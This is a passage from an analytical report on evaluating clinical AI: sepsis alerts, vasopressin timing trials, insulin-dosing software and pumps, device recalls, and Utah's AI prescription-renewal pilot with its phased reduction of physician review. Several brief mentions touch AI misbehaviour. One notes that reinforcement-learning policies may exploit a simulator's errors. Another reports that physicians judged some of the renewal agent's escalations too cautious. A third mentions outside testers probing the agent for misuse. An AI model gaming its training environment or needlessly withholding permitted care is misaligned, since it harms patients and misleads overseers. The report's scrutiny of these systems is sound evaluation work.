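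Even with perfect adjustment, comparing quick and slower responses to TREWS alerts would estimate only the benefit of answering an alert quickly. A hospital deciding whether to buy the system needs to know whether patients do better with alerts than without them. If the alerts distracted staff from other work, as the kidney alerts may have done, comparing response times would not reveal it.

Other writers do not make this distinction. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* treats the result as evidence that an alert can improve outcomes, and *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, published in October 2026, calls the study a trial that "showed reduced sepsis mortality".

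Randomised evidence on sepsis alerts is stronger on speed of treatment than on survival. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a cluster-randomised trial of a machine-learning alert at one centre in Thailand. About 68 per cent of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60 per cent in the control group.

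### Early or late vasopressin

OVISS, the study of past records, suggested that patients in septic shock do better when doctors add vasopressin early. An article in CHEST Physician included a comment that outcomes "are better when vasopressin is started earlier", but also noted the lack of randomised trials on timing. Other records suggest the opposite. *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock* (de Nadal, 2026) studied 155 patients at a hospital whose protocol started vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose of 0.25 µg/kg/min. Among patients whose doctors broke the protocol, an irregular heart rhythm developed in 47 per cent of those given vasopressin early and 13 per cent of those whose doctors withheld it. The early group had only about 19 people, and de Nadal warns against drawing causal conclusions.

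Intermountain Health ran a large trial at 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho (NCT06217562) that directly tested when to add vasopressin in septic shock. Each hospital alternated monthly between an early and a late strategy, so it served as its own comparison. The early strategy recommended adding vasopressin once norepinephrine reached 0.1 µg/kg/min, according to Biotech Hunter's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial*. The late threshold was 0.4, and clinicians could depart from either strategy, according to the University of Aberdeen's copy of the trial record.

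The trial was planned to enrol 2,050 patients. Quotidiano Sanità's *Shock settico. Anticipare la vasopressina non migliora sopravvivenza e recupero* (2026) reported in October that it had included 3,959, and that starting vasopressin earlier improved neither survival nor recovery. Europa Press' *Sepsis* (2026) reported the same finding a week later. If about 30 per cent of patients died, a trial of this size could reliably detect a difference of about 4 percentage points, without allowing for clustering. It could have missed a smaller benefit, especially if many doctors did not follow the recommended threshold.

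The second trial, NCT06709573, is a pilot at the Cleveland Clinic with a planned 300 patients. FindATrial's *Early versus standard timing of vasopressin for adults with septic shock* explains that software in the hospital's record system randomises patients to early or standard timing. The pilot mainly tests whether the software can produce two groups that start the drug at different norepinephrine doses, according to Decentrialz's *Early Versus Late Adjunctive Vasopressin in Septic Shock*. This is worth checking first because a trial can't show much if both groups get nearly the same treatment. The pilot was still recruiting in March 2026, and no results have appeared.

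### What a fixed threshold reveals about a learned policy

The Intermountain trial tested a fixed threshold of norepinephrine dose rather than the learned OVISS rule, which also uses lactate, organ failure and other measurements to choose when to start vasopressin in each patient. The rule could therefore be useful even if starting vasopressin early has no effect on average. Suppose an early start lowers mortality by 3 percentage points in half of patients and raises it by 3 points in the rest. A trial comparing early with late starts would find no difference overall, but a policy that started vasopressin early only in the patients who benefit would lower overall mortality by 1.5 points compared with starting late for everyone. A trial would need about 14,400 patients per group to detect that difference.

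This defence is weak for OVISS. Its rule would have given vasopressin to most patients, so it was not very selective. The median norepinephrine doses at which the rule and the doctors started vasopressin also both fall between the trial's thresholds of 0.1 and 0.4. If most of the rule's apparent benefit came from starting earlier, the trial should have shown some of it. The result counts against that explanation and makes confounding in the records more likely. It does not settle whether patients benefit when the rule chooses the moment for each of them. Testing that would need a trial of the learned rule against a simple early threshold.

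The AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave. ARISE FLUIDS (Peake and Macdonald, 2026), an emergency department trial published in June 2026, compared a similar approach, early vasopressors and restricted fluids, with more fluids and later vasopressors. Mortality at 90 days did not differ, and a clinician who reviewed the trial for the McMaster Optimal Aging Portal called the outcomes nearly identical. The trial does not refute the AI Clinician, which recommends treatment later, in intensive care, and varies its doses. But a general shift from fluids to vasopressors now looks unlikely to produce the very large gain that the AI Clinician's developers estimated from past records.

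### Hiding the advice from the control group

A planned trial in Massachusetts, NCT07293078, would test a language model in intensive care. According to Syfrah (2025), a site that republishes trial registrations, staff would send each patient's de-identified admission data to ChatGPT-5, which would return possible diagnoses and suggested treatments. The admitting team would see this advice for half of the 1,000 patients, and the researchers would withhold it from clinicians for the other half.

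The hidden advice could also reduce the number of patients a trial needs. Patients for whom the advice agrees with the clinician's plan dilute the result, because the advice can't change much for them. If clinicians in both groups write down a plan before anyone sees the advice, analysts can compare the groups using only the patients for whom plan and advice differ. They need the hidden advice to identify these patients in the control group. The comparison stays fair because chance still decided who saw the advice. In the earlier example, where care changes for 40 per cent of patients, a trial could then recruit about 8,900 patients per group instead of 22,600, provided that those 40 per cent are the ones whose plan and advice differ.

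The Massachusetts trial is too small to settle whether the advice saves lives. With 500 patients per group and 30 per cent mortality, it could reliably detect only a fall of about 8 percentage points or more. Its main outcome is instead the share of patients with at least one clinically important error in diagnosis or treatment during the first week. Reviewers judge this from the charts without knowing which group a patient was in. As in Nairobi, fuller notes could make the same care look better or expose more of its errors. Doctors will also treat patients in both groups, and the design does not stop them from consulting a language model of their own for a control patient.

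The trial of ChatGPT-5 had not begun recruiting by May 2026, according to ClinicalTrialsFind's *Point-of-Care AI Assistance and Critical Care Outcomes*. The investigators expect their main results at the end of 2028, three years after they registered the trial, and by then hospitals will be choosing among much newer models.

### Reporting which system the trial tested

Readers of any such trial need to know exactly what software the patients' doctors used. CONSORT-AI, presented in *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, adds 14 items for this purpose to the standard guideline for reporting randomised trials. The items include descriptions of the system, the skills its users need, the setting, and how investigators handled the system's inputs and outputs.

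Trials follow the reporting guideline well on average, but many omit some of its most important items. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* examined 65 trials and found that the median trial reported 90 per cent of the items in the guideline. Many did not state the version of the algorithm, say whether others could obtain the system or its code, or refer to a protocol. A hospital needs the version number to tell whether the software on sale is the software that the trial tested, and readers need the protocol to check whether the investigators chose a subgroup or an outcome after seeing the data.

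## Insulin dosing from simulation to unattended use

People with type 1 diabetes already wear pumps at home with software that doses insulin without anyone approving each dose. In type 2 diabetes, which is far more common, the body makes some insulin but responds poorly to it. For these patients, hospital doctors still confirm the doses that software recommends. Trials in both groups mostly measure *time in range*, the share of the day that glucose is between 70 and 180 mg/dL.

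### A simulated patient inside the software

*Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes RL-DITR, a system that adjusts insulin for hospital patients. The team developed it from the records of 12,981 patients at two hospitals in Shanghai. These records can't show what a different dose would have done, so they first trained a patient model, a neural network that predicts how a patient's glucose will respond to a dose. They then trained a policy by having it choose doses for patients simulated by that model.

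To plan a day of treatment, the two parts take turns:

1. A network condenses the patient's history into a list of numbers, the state.
2. The policy proposes a dose between 1 and 40 units.
3. The patient model takes the state and the dose, and predicts the next state, the glucose reading and the reward.
4. The policy proposes a dose for the predicted state, and so on through seven points in the day: before and after each meal, and at bedtime.

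The system keeps the ten best-scoring sequences of doses at each point and recommends the best one at the end.

The reward comes from a standard glucose risk score. The printed formula seems to misplace a bracket, but with the bracket in its usual position, the reward is +1 near 112 mg/dL, about 0 at 180 and −1 above roughly 220. Any reading below 70 also scores −1, so the policy gets no extra reward for raising glucose from a dangerous 40 to a mildly low 65.

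The patient model's glucose predictions were off by an average of 38 mg/dL on the internal test records and 41 on the external ones. With an error of that size, a patient predicted to be at 100 could actually be at 62. Wang and colleagues also penalised the policy during training for departing from the doses clinicians had given. With a patient model this imprecise, that penalty is probably a main reason the doses stay safe, but it also limits how much the policy can improve on the clinicians.

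### From 1.10 units to 16 patients

RL-DITR's doses differed from the clinicians' by an average of 1.10 units on the internal test records and 1.20 on the external records. These figures measure how closely the policy imitates clinicians, though the paper's abstract presents the first as superior dosing. An average can also hide a dangerous dose. If 19 of 20 doses matched exactly and the last was 22 units too high, the average error would still be 1.10.

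The team next compared the system with 15 physicians on 226 insulin doses for 40 past patients. Three specialists, each with at least 15 years of experience, agreed on a reference dose for each case.

| Who chose the dose | Average difference from the specialists' dose (units) |
|---|---|
| Junior physicians (1–3 years of experience) | 1.46 |
| Intermediate physicians (4–7 years) | 1.27 |
| RL-DITR | 1.18 |
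| Senior physicians (8–20 years) | 0.95 |

The specialists worked at Zhongshan Hospital, one of the two that supplied the training records, so some of the system's advantage over junior physicians may come from having been trained on that hospital's practices. At a third hospital, which supplied no training data, experts who did not know which plan was which preferred the system's plan to the treating doctor's in 64 per cent of comparisons, and in 66 per cent when they repeated the review at least two weeks later. They judged only written plans, and no patient in this comparison had received the system's doses.

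In May 2022, doctors at Zhongshan reviewed 40 live recommendations for 20 patients and decided at the bedside whether to use them. After working with the system for at least two weeks, they did a second review and adopted 77.5 per cent of the recommendations, well above the share in the first. Wang and colleagues interpret the rise as growing trust, but the adoption rate would also rise if doctors checked the recommendations less carefully once they were used to the system.

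The last step was a trial in which all 16 hospital patients received the system's advice for up to five days. Doctors reviewed the doses twice a day and could reject them, but accepted 90.2 per cent. Average daily glucose fell from 200 mg/dL in the first 24 hours to 155 mg/dL in the last 24. Time in the target range rose from 61 to 86 per cent, time below 70 mg/dL stayed at just over 1 per cent, and no patient had severe hypoglycaemia.

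The trial had no control group, so it can't show how much of this fall the software caused. The patients had been admitted to get their glucose under control, and they ate standard meals. Before the trial, the team estimated from earlier patients and published data that clinicians' own adjustments would lower glucose by about 45 mg/dL, the same fall they later observed. The trial showed that the system could read live records and produce doses that doctors were willing to give.

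### The randomised trial of a related system

Some of the same researchers ran a randomised trial of iNCDSS, another insulin dosing system from Zhongshan Hospital. It apparently does not use reinforcement learning. *Real-time artificial intelligence assisted insulin dosage titration system for glucose control* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which the trial cites for the system, reports that the best model was XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. The team trained it on 38,406 recorded insulin doses. Before the randomised trial, the system went through an uncontrolled trial in 23 patients, where doctors accepted 97.8 per cent of its doses.

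*Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of 149 patients with poorly controlled type 2 diabetes at three Chinese hospitals. For five days, 75 of them received doses based on the software's advice. Three senior specialists, each with more than ten years of experience, chose the doses for the other 74. The trial tested whether the software was non-inferior to the specialists, with a margin of 6 percentage points of time in the target glucose range, or about an hour and a half a day.

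| | iNCDSS | Senior physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Time in range (70–180 mg/dL) | 76.4% | 73.6% |
| Time above 250 mg/dL | 4.0% | 4.2% |
| Time from 54 to 70 mg/dL | 3.3% | 3.1% |
| Patients with a reading below 40 mg/dL | 0 | 0 |

Time in range was an estimated 2.7 percentage points higher with the software (95 per cent interval −2.7 to 8.0). The software passed, since even the lower end of the interval is only about 40 fewer minutes in range a day. The result does not show that the software was better. Glucose before breakfast was lower in the software group, but that was one of many secondary comparisons.

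Doctors reviewed each recommendation on their morning round before it was used. In a non-inferiority trial, overruling can hide the harm that software would do alone, but these doctors adopted 752 of 760 recommendations, so the average results are close to what the software's own doses would have produced. The eight recommendations they overruled matter more for safety. If all eight were dangerous and each was meant for a different patient, about one patient in nine would have received a dangerous dose without review. A hospital that wanted to drop the review would need to know why the doctors overruled them. No patient had a severe low, but this is limited evidence of safety because with 75 patients the true rate could still be almost 4 per cent.

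A similar trial in Beijing tested a learning-based algorithm for mealtime doses, again under a physician's supervision. *A Randomized Clinical Trial for Meal Bolus Decision Using Learning-based Control* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2024) randomised 119 adults with type 2 diabetes and found a median time in range of 72.4 per cent with the algorithm and 71.2 per cent with physicians alone. The interval for the difference ran from −6.0 to 10.9 percentage points. Its lower end was within the trial's margin of 7.5 points but would have been right at the limit of the margin Ying and colleagues used.

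### Adjusting insulin at home

Outside hospital, the problem is usually that nobody adjusts the dose often enough. The University of Virginia's *New CDT Algorithm Can Better Manage Type 2 Diabetes, Study Finds* (2026) describes a 16-week randomised trial, with 30 people, of an algorithm that reads two weeks of glucose sensor data and recommends a new dose of long-acting insulin each week. Time in the target glucose range rose from 54.1 to 75.3 per cent with the algorithm, and from 50.2 to 55.3 per cent among people who adjusted their insulin using their own blood tests.

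A gain 16 points larger than the control group's is striking, but the trial was small and changed more than the dosing rule. The University of Virginia's registry entry for the trial, *The Effect and Safety of a Novel CGM-Based Titration Algorithm*, gives a 2:1 ratio of algorithm to control participants, which implies groups of about 20 and 10. The control group could not see their sensor readings. If the algorithm group could see theirs, they may also have changed what they ate. The system included a review by the clinical team, so the dosing was not clearly unattended.

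*Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026) includes an eight-week trial in which people with type 2 diabetes told an Amazon Alexa device their morning glucose and were immediately told their new insulin dose. Clinicians had approved the dosing rule, but nobody approved the individual doses. Among the 32 participants, 81 per cent of those using the assistant reached their glucose goal, compared with 25 per cent of those under ordinary care. The assistant group averaged 7.3 dose changes, compared with 1.6 under ordinary care. The rule was a conventional guideline, so the benefit probably came from applying it promptly. Participants reported their own readings, which makes the result less certain.

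Aberer, Hochfellner and colleagues (2026), in *Glycemic Efficacy and Safety by Using Insulin Degludec and Aspart*, tested algorithm-guided dosing in hospital without a control group. Sun Yat-sen University's *Efficacy and Safety of an Intelligent Insulin-Dosing Decision Support System* lists a completed randomised trial in adults starting long-acting insulin. The trial's results do not seem to have appeared.

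Advice has been less successful in type 1 diabetes, where people may choose several doses a day. Rodrigues and colleagues describe ABC4D, a calculator that learned from each user's earlier meals. Users accepted 78.7 per cent of its doses, compared with 93.5 per cent from a calculator that did not learn, and their time in range did not improve. A second learning calculator, PEPPER, also showed no clear benefit. Software that advised on changes to pump settings did match physicians in a trial of pump users. *Utility and precision evidence of technology* reports that the trial randomised 122 people for six months, and *Transparency and Validity of Artificial Intelligence Applications in Pediatric Diabetes* reports that the two groups spent 50.2 and 51.6 per cent of their time in range.

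### How a closed-loop pump chooses a dose

A closed-loop pump avoids the problem of ignored advice by delivering the insulin itself. A sensor under the skin sends a glucose reading every five minutes, and after each reading the pump's software predicts where glucose is heading and adjusts the flow of insulin. Most systems are *hybrid*, meaning that they adjust background insulin on their own but the user still enters meals and confirms the doses for them. Users enter meals because insulin delivered under the skin acts too slowly to match a meal if the pump responds only once glucose is rising.

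Control-IQ, the software in Tandem's insulin pumps, shows how designers limit each dose. It predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead, reduces background insulin when the prediction falls below 112.5 mg/dL, and stops it below 70. If the prediction is above 180, the pump can add a correction dose at most once an hour. This dose is 60 per cent of the calculated amount, up to a maximum of 6 units.

Suppose the pump predicts 210 mg/dL for a user whose glucose falls by 50 for each unit and who has no earlier insulin still acting. Reaching the target of 110 would take 2 units, and the pump gives 60% of that, or 1.2 units. If the sensor was reading 80 too high, the correct prediction was 130, and the 1.2 units bring the user down to 70. The full 2 units would have brought them down to 30. The pump also gets 12 more readings before it can give another correction, and it can cut the background insulin in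 the meantime. The limit on each dose matters because the pump can't remove insulin it has already delivered.

When the sensor fails, the software cannot make predictions, so after a short gap the pump returns to a background rate that the user and clinician programmed in advance. This fallback is an established treatment, since pump users relied on such fixed rates before closed-loop systems existed.

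### From the clinic to the home

Developers reduced supervision of these pumps gradually. After the FDA accepted simulated patients in place of animal tests in 2008, the first trials took place in research clinics, where staff could draw volunteers' blood and treat low blood sugar within minutes. Trials then moved to diabetes camps and hotels, because participants could eat and exercise more normally there with medical staff nearby.

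Phillip, Battelino and colleagues reported an early camp study in 2013 in which 56 young people in Israel, Slovenia and Germany spent one night with a closed-loop system and another with an ordinary pump and sensor. Glucose fell below 63 mg/dL seven times on the closed-loop nights and 22 times on the others. Night was a sensible time to start because people aren't usually eating and low glucose can go unnoticed.

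Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, the first hybrid system that the FDA approved, reached the market based on a home study without a control group. Bergenstal and colleagues followed 124 people for three months, including six days in a hotel, and saw no episodes of severe low blood sugar. The results supported the system's safety but could not separate the benefit of the pump from the benefit of joining a study.

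Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues tested Control-IQ in a randomised trial of 168 people with type 1 diabetes, published in 2019. Over six months, time in range rose from 61 to 71 per cent with the closed loop and stayed at 59 per cent in the control group, who used a sensor with a pump that did not adjust itself. After adjustment, the difference was 11 percentage points, or about 2.6 hours a day. No one in either group had severe low blood sugar. One person in the closed-loop group developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids caused by a lack of insulin, after the tubing that delivered the insulin failed.

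*Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* describes a later 13-week trial of Tandem's newer Control-IQ+ in 319 people with type 2 diabetes. The main measure was HbA1c, which reflects average blood glucose over about three months. It fell from 8.2 to 7.3 per cent with the pump and from 8.1 to 7.8 per cent with the participants' existing insulin treatment. Time in range rose from 48 to 64 per cent in the pump group. Both groups used sensors, so this trial isolates the effect of the pump better than the Virginia trial isolates the effect of its algorithm.

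### Engineered and learned controllers

None of the main commercial pumps runs a policy that reinforcement learning derived from patient records. Engineers designed their controllers from equations and explicit rules. The MiniMed pumps build on a *PID controller*, which sets the insulin rate from the gap e between current and target glucose:

insulin rate = K₁ × e + K₂ × (sum of past e) + K₃ × (rate of change of e)

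The first term responds to high glucose now, the second to glucose that has stayed high, and the third to a rapid rise. The constants K₁, K₂ and K₃ determine how strongly the pump reacts, and further terms account for insulin that is still acting. Omnipod 5, Insulet's tubeless pump, uses *model predictive control*. Its software predicts glucose under several possible insulin plans, picks the one with the best predicted result, delivers only the first step, and plans again at the next reading. RL-DITR plans ahead similarly, but with a model it learned from hospital records.

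Engineered pumps still adapt to their users. Omnipod 5, for example, updates its estimate of a person's daily insulin needs from recent use. But these updates change a few numbers in a fixed design, and testers can check in advance how the pump behaves at the extremes of those numbers.

Researchers have begun to put neural networks into insulin pumps, mostly to copy an engineered controller. Rodrigues and colleagues describe a network trained on about 4.5 million simulated days of a University of Virginia controller. In a hotel study, each participant spent one 20-hour session with the network and another with the original. Time in range was 86.1 per cent with the network and 87.3 per cent with the original. When both controllers received identical inputs, their doses differed by an average of 0.031 units an hour. The network's main advantage is that it needed about a sixth of the computing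 time, since a copy would not be expected to treat patients better than the original.

A much smaller network, in a system called AIDANET, ran for a week in six adults living at home. During periods when they announced no meals, their glucose was in range 67.7 per cent of the time. Another experimental pump adds a learned component that predicts low glucose and suspends insulin. In a 12-hour clinic session, it produced slightly less time below range than a rival system with the same component, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Limiting the learned component to suspending insulin is cautious because the component can't cause an overdose, though suspending insulin too often would leave glucose high.

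Policies trained by reinforcement learning for type 1 diabetes have mostly stayed in simulation. *An Insulin Bolus Advisor for Type 1 Diabetes Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out that a learning program begins by trying poor doses to find out what happens. This can't be allowed on patients, so researchers train such policies on the UVA/Padova simulator, but a policy may learn to exploit the simulator's errors.

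### Recalls after years of use

Recall notices from 2025 and 2026 describe what went wrong once many people relied on these pumps. In the US, a recall may involve a software update or new instructions without taking the device off the market. Class I recalls are the most serious.

Two recalls concerned the dosing software. One began in August 2025 and covered 122,958 units (RegDataLab, *Z-0232-2026*, 2025). Some versions of Tandem's software had a defect that could cause an unexpected automatic correction dose when the pump was paired with a particular sensor, which could lead to low glucose (AI Analytics, *FDA recall Z-0232-2026*).

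The other defect arose when the pump temporarily lost contact with its sensor. If glucose was above 255 mg/dL at the start or end of the gap, the software got the glucose trend wrong and could give too much or too little insulin, according to ItsRecalled, which lists the recall as Class I. An entry in the FDA's database that seems to describe the same recall covers only 85 units. That entry includes instructions for users to turn off Control-IQ+ immediately and continue on their programmed insulin rates. Separate tests with and without a working sensor would not have exposed this fault, because it appeared in the change from one condition to the other.

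Most of the reported injuries, however, involved pumps that stopped delivering insulin. ACP's *Diabetes devices recalled, generics approved* (2025) links 700 adverse events and 59 injuries to a speaker fault in Tandem's t:slim X2 that could shut off delivery. Tandem's smaller pump, the Mobi, could wrongly detect a motor problem and stop. MedTech Dive reports four serious injuries from that fault, which the FDA placed in its most serious recall class in November 2025.

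A larger recall of the Mobi followed a year later, because some pumps raised false blockage alarms and suspended insulin until the user acknowledged the alarm and restarted delivery. By 28 October 2026 Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths, according to Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026). Stopping in response to a suspected fault is less safe for an insulin pump than for many other machines, because a person with type 1 diabetes can become seriously ill within hours without insulin, particularly if the alarm sounds while they are asleep.

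Insulin from an Omnipod 5 could fail to reach the body even while the pump was running. RegDataLab's *Z-1797-2026* (2026) lists 1,240,115 pods from 49 lots that might have torn internal tubing, which lets insulin leak into the device. The FDA's *Insulin Pump Recall* (2026) notes that users might not be able to detect the defect. The control loop can't measure the leak either, so the software receives high glucose readings while counting the leaked insulin as insulin that is about to act. An FDA (2026) database entry indicates that a warning might come only indirectly, from the limits on automated delivery.

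These counts cannot be turned into a rate of harm because the notices omit how many people were using the affected devices and for how long, and a reported injury does not prove that the device caused it. The counts do show that a safe pump needs more than a good dosing algorithm. A trial with a few hundred participants would probably not include enough pods from a faulty lot to reveal the problem.

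### Why insulin advanced further than sepsis

With 288 glucose readings a day from each patient, insulin trials can be far smaller than sepsis trials that measure survival. Ying and colleagues expected time in range to vary between patients with a standard deviation of 12 points. With their margin of 6 points and 80 per cent power, the number of patients in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 12² / 6² ≈ 63

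or about 140 in total after allowing for dropouts. The example in the previous section, a fall in deaths from 30 to 27 per cent, needed about 3,550 in each group.

Insulin also wears off within hours or days, so the same person can try two systems in turn. Seven of the 11 randomised trials in the scoping review *Artificial Intelligence in Type 1 Diabetes Management* used this crossover design, which removes most of the differences between patients from the comparison. The design doesn't suit sepsis, because investigators can't treat the same episode twice.

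Quick feedback also helps the pump correct its dosing errors. If it gives slightly too little insulin, glucose rises and the next few readings prompt it to give more, so it can keep glucose roughly in range without an accurate estimate of the user's insulin sensitivity. A sepsis policy can respond to blood pressure in the same way, but blood pressure doesn't reliably predict whether the patient will survive. Glucose is a better predictor of outcomes in diabetes, because long trials have linked lower average glucose to less damage to the eyes, kidneys and nerves. Even so, five days of good readings on a hospital ward can't show that a system prevents such damage.

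Insulin developers also had a simulator they could check against measurements in people, and a dose cap (6 units, or 60 per cent of a correction) that reliably makes an overdose less severe. In septic shock, too little vasopressor can be as dangerous as too much, so a cap that protects one patient may harm another. The insulin pump can fall back to a preset rate, but this would be risky in septic shock, where a patient's needs can change completely within an hour.

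Diabetes researchers could describe the body's response to insulin in equations, and engineers could build controllers from them. Sepsis researchers turned to learning from hospital records largely because they had no such equations. The success of closed-loop pumps is therefore good evidence that software can dose a drug unattended, but weak evidence that policies learned from records can do so. RL-DITR, the insulin system closest in method to the AI Clinician, was used to treat 16 patients in a published trial, with a doctor confirming its doses.

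## Removing physician review in steps, and monitoring afterwards

Since January 2026, patients in Utah have been able to ask an AI agent to renew a prescription that has run out. Doctronic, the agent's developer, charges $4 per renewal, according to MedBound Times' *Utah Becomes First State to Launch AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*. Makers of insulin pumps reduced supervision over many years and several products, whereas Utah plans to reduce it within a single pilot. Under the plan, physicians first approve every renewal, then check renewals already issued, and finally check only a sample.

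Utah normally reserves these decisions for licensed clinicians. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can waive such a rule for one company for a limited time, if the agency that enforces the rule agrees. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* sets out the terms for Doctronic. Despite its title, the parties signed it in October 2025.

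### What the agent checks

Each request goes through five steps:

1. *Identity.* An outside service confirms who the patient is, so that nobody can collect extra drugs through several accounts.
2. *Prescription.* The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The agent reads the drug and dose and matches the name to the patient.
3. *Recent changes.* The agent searches Surescripts, a national network for prescription data, for a newer prescription.
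4. *Interview.* It asks why the patient takes the drug, whether it works, and about side effects, symptoms, allergies, recent illness, laboratory tests and other medicines.
5. *Decision.* It applies clinical guidelines, then either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician.

The agent can't start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance (a drug legally restricted because of its risk of abuse). It may renew only drugs on an approved list, the formulary, which originally had 191 entries. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician in person or by video.

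A case goes to a physician if Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, the information conflicts, the patient may have a complication from the drug, or the case is too complex. The agreement refers to "predetermined safety thresholds" for complexity but doesn't specify them. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician at any point. But if the agent can't read the label or match the name, it turns the patient away with an email address for technical support.

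### The three phases

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, plus escalated cases each quarter and overall performance each year |

In phase two, physicians review renewals after they are issued, so they can cut a bad renewal short but can no longer prevent it. If they review it the next day, the patient could avoid most of a 90-day supply of the wrong drug, but much less if they review it a month later. The agreement sets no deadline for this review, though the state has since described it as happening soon after the prescription is issued.

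The signed agreement and the state's own description both require a review of every case in phase two. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company checks only 10 per cent of cases in that phase, but the agreement and the state's description are more reliable sources.

Reports also differ on whether the figure of 250 applies in total or to each type of drug. MedBound Times reported 250 prescriptions in each medication class, while the agreement specifies 250 patients in total. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the state changed the rule. The pilot originally advanced after 250 prescriptions in total, but each medication group now advances separately after 250 prescriptions of its own. The office still has to approve each move.

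The new rule is stricter. With nine groups, for example, physicians would review 2,250 prescriptions before they were issued, instead of 250. But a group can still mix risky drugs with low-risk ones. The formulary's class for inflammation and pain contains acetaminophen (paracetamol), asthma inhalers and the steroid prednisone. If the groups follow these classes, common low-risk drugs could fill the quota before physicians had reviewed many renewals of the risky ones.

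### Benchmarks without pass marks

The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase. Phase one covers how often the agent approves a request, how often physicians agree with the agent, and how often the prescription reaches the pharmacy. Later phases add requests for a human reviewer, patient satisfaction and speed. None of these benchmarks has a pass mark, so the agreement does not show what result would keep Doctronic in phase one.

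Utah set pass marks in a later agreement with Legion Health, whose agent renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, physicians must agree with more than 98 per cent of the agent's first 250 decisions and more than 99 per cent of the next 1,000.

The first mark allows at most 4 disagreements in 250. An agent with a true agreement rate of 97 per cent would pass about one time in eight by luck, and one with a true rate of 99 per cent would fail about one time in nine. The mark also counts every disagreement equally, whether it concerns an overdue cholesterol test or a dangerous drug interaction.

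### What a clean record allows

If a share p of the agent's decisions is seriously wrong, and the errors are independent, the chance of finding none in n reviews is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest error rate that would still produce a clean record 5 per cent of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If reviewers find no serious errors in 250 reviews, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2 per cent, or about 120 bad renewals in 10,000. If they find none in 1,250, it could be as high as 0.24 per cent, or 24 in 10,000. A single serious error among the first 250 would raise the upper limit to about 1.9 per cent.

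The first two phases can be combined into 1,250 reviews only if the software stayed the same throughout. The calculation also depends on reviewers recognising every error and on future patients resembling those already seen. Under the newer rule, the limit of 1.2 per cent applies to each medication group separately, because an error-free record with blood pressure drugs is little evidence that the software will handle antidepressants correctly.

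Sampling in phase three finds rare errors slowly. Suppose the agent issues 1,000 renewals a month and one of them is harmful. Physicians who review a random 5 per cent would find a harmful renewal about every 20 months, and would have a 55 per cent chance of finding none in a full year. With a 10 per cent sample, they would find one about every 10 months. Reviewers also miss some of the harmful renewals they see. If they recognised 83 per cent of them, the share of unsafe doses that physicians stopped in the simulated ward round, a 5 per cent sample would find one about every 24 months.

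When physicians review a 5 per cent sample of renewals, they see an average of one in every 20 harmful ones, whatever the error rate. If that rate rose tenfold, they would find the first harmful renewal sooner, but about 20 patients would still have received one by then.

Physicians would find harmful renewals sooner if they reviewed the riskiest ones more often. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 renewals involve higher-risk drugs and account for 80 per cent of the harm. If physicians spend 40 of their 50 reviews on those drugs and 10 on the rest, they find a harmful renewal about every 3 months instead of every 20. They need the other 10 reviews in case the designers misjudged which drugs are risky. The agreement's quarterly analysis of escalated cases is less useful for finding missed errors, because a physician has already seen those cases and the undetected errors are among the renewals the agent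 approved.

### The first five months

In May 2026, Utah published results from the first five months. They come from Doctronic's own physicians, and Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small. The table converts the published percentages to counts per 1,000 requests.

| Agent's decision | Physician's judgement | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew (72%) | Agreed | 655 |
| Renew | Wanted more information | 65 |
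| Escalate (28%) | Escalation appropriate | 193 |
| Escalate | Escalation too cautious | 87 |

Physicians agreed with 91 per cent of the recommended renewals, well below the 98 per cent that Legion has to exceed. In the other 9 per cent, they asked for more information, such as a laboratory result. Such a request doesn't necessarily mean the renewal was dangerous.

A second physician then reviewed the disputed renewals and agreed with the agent on most of them. In 97 per cent of cases, at least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate. This figure favours the agent because a second opinion could only raise its score. The renewals that the first physician approved apparently did not get a second review. If second physicians had questioned 9 per cent of those too, both physicians would have approved only 83 per cent of the agent's recommendations.

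The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state medical board, adds that reviewers agree with the agent as often as they agree with each other. Disagreement between physicians is a sensible baseline, since they often differ on whether a patient needs another test. But equal rates can hide different kinds of error. Two physicians might disagree about how recent a blood test should be, while an agent might overlook an interaction that either of them would catch.

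The physicians also judged each renewal from the information the agent had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention kidney disease and the agent did not find out, the renewal could look correct to every reviewer. The state has begun an independent check of Doctronic's data, but this would not solve the problem unless the reviewers also had the patient's medical records.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents about three months into the pilot. Doctronic rated the risk in its disagreements with physicians as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers who tried to misuse the agent found potential vulnerabilities, but the office judged that its safeguards made harm to typical users much less likely. The office did not yet have strong evidence of benefit because most measures of benefit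 were planned for later phases.

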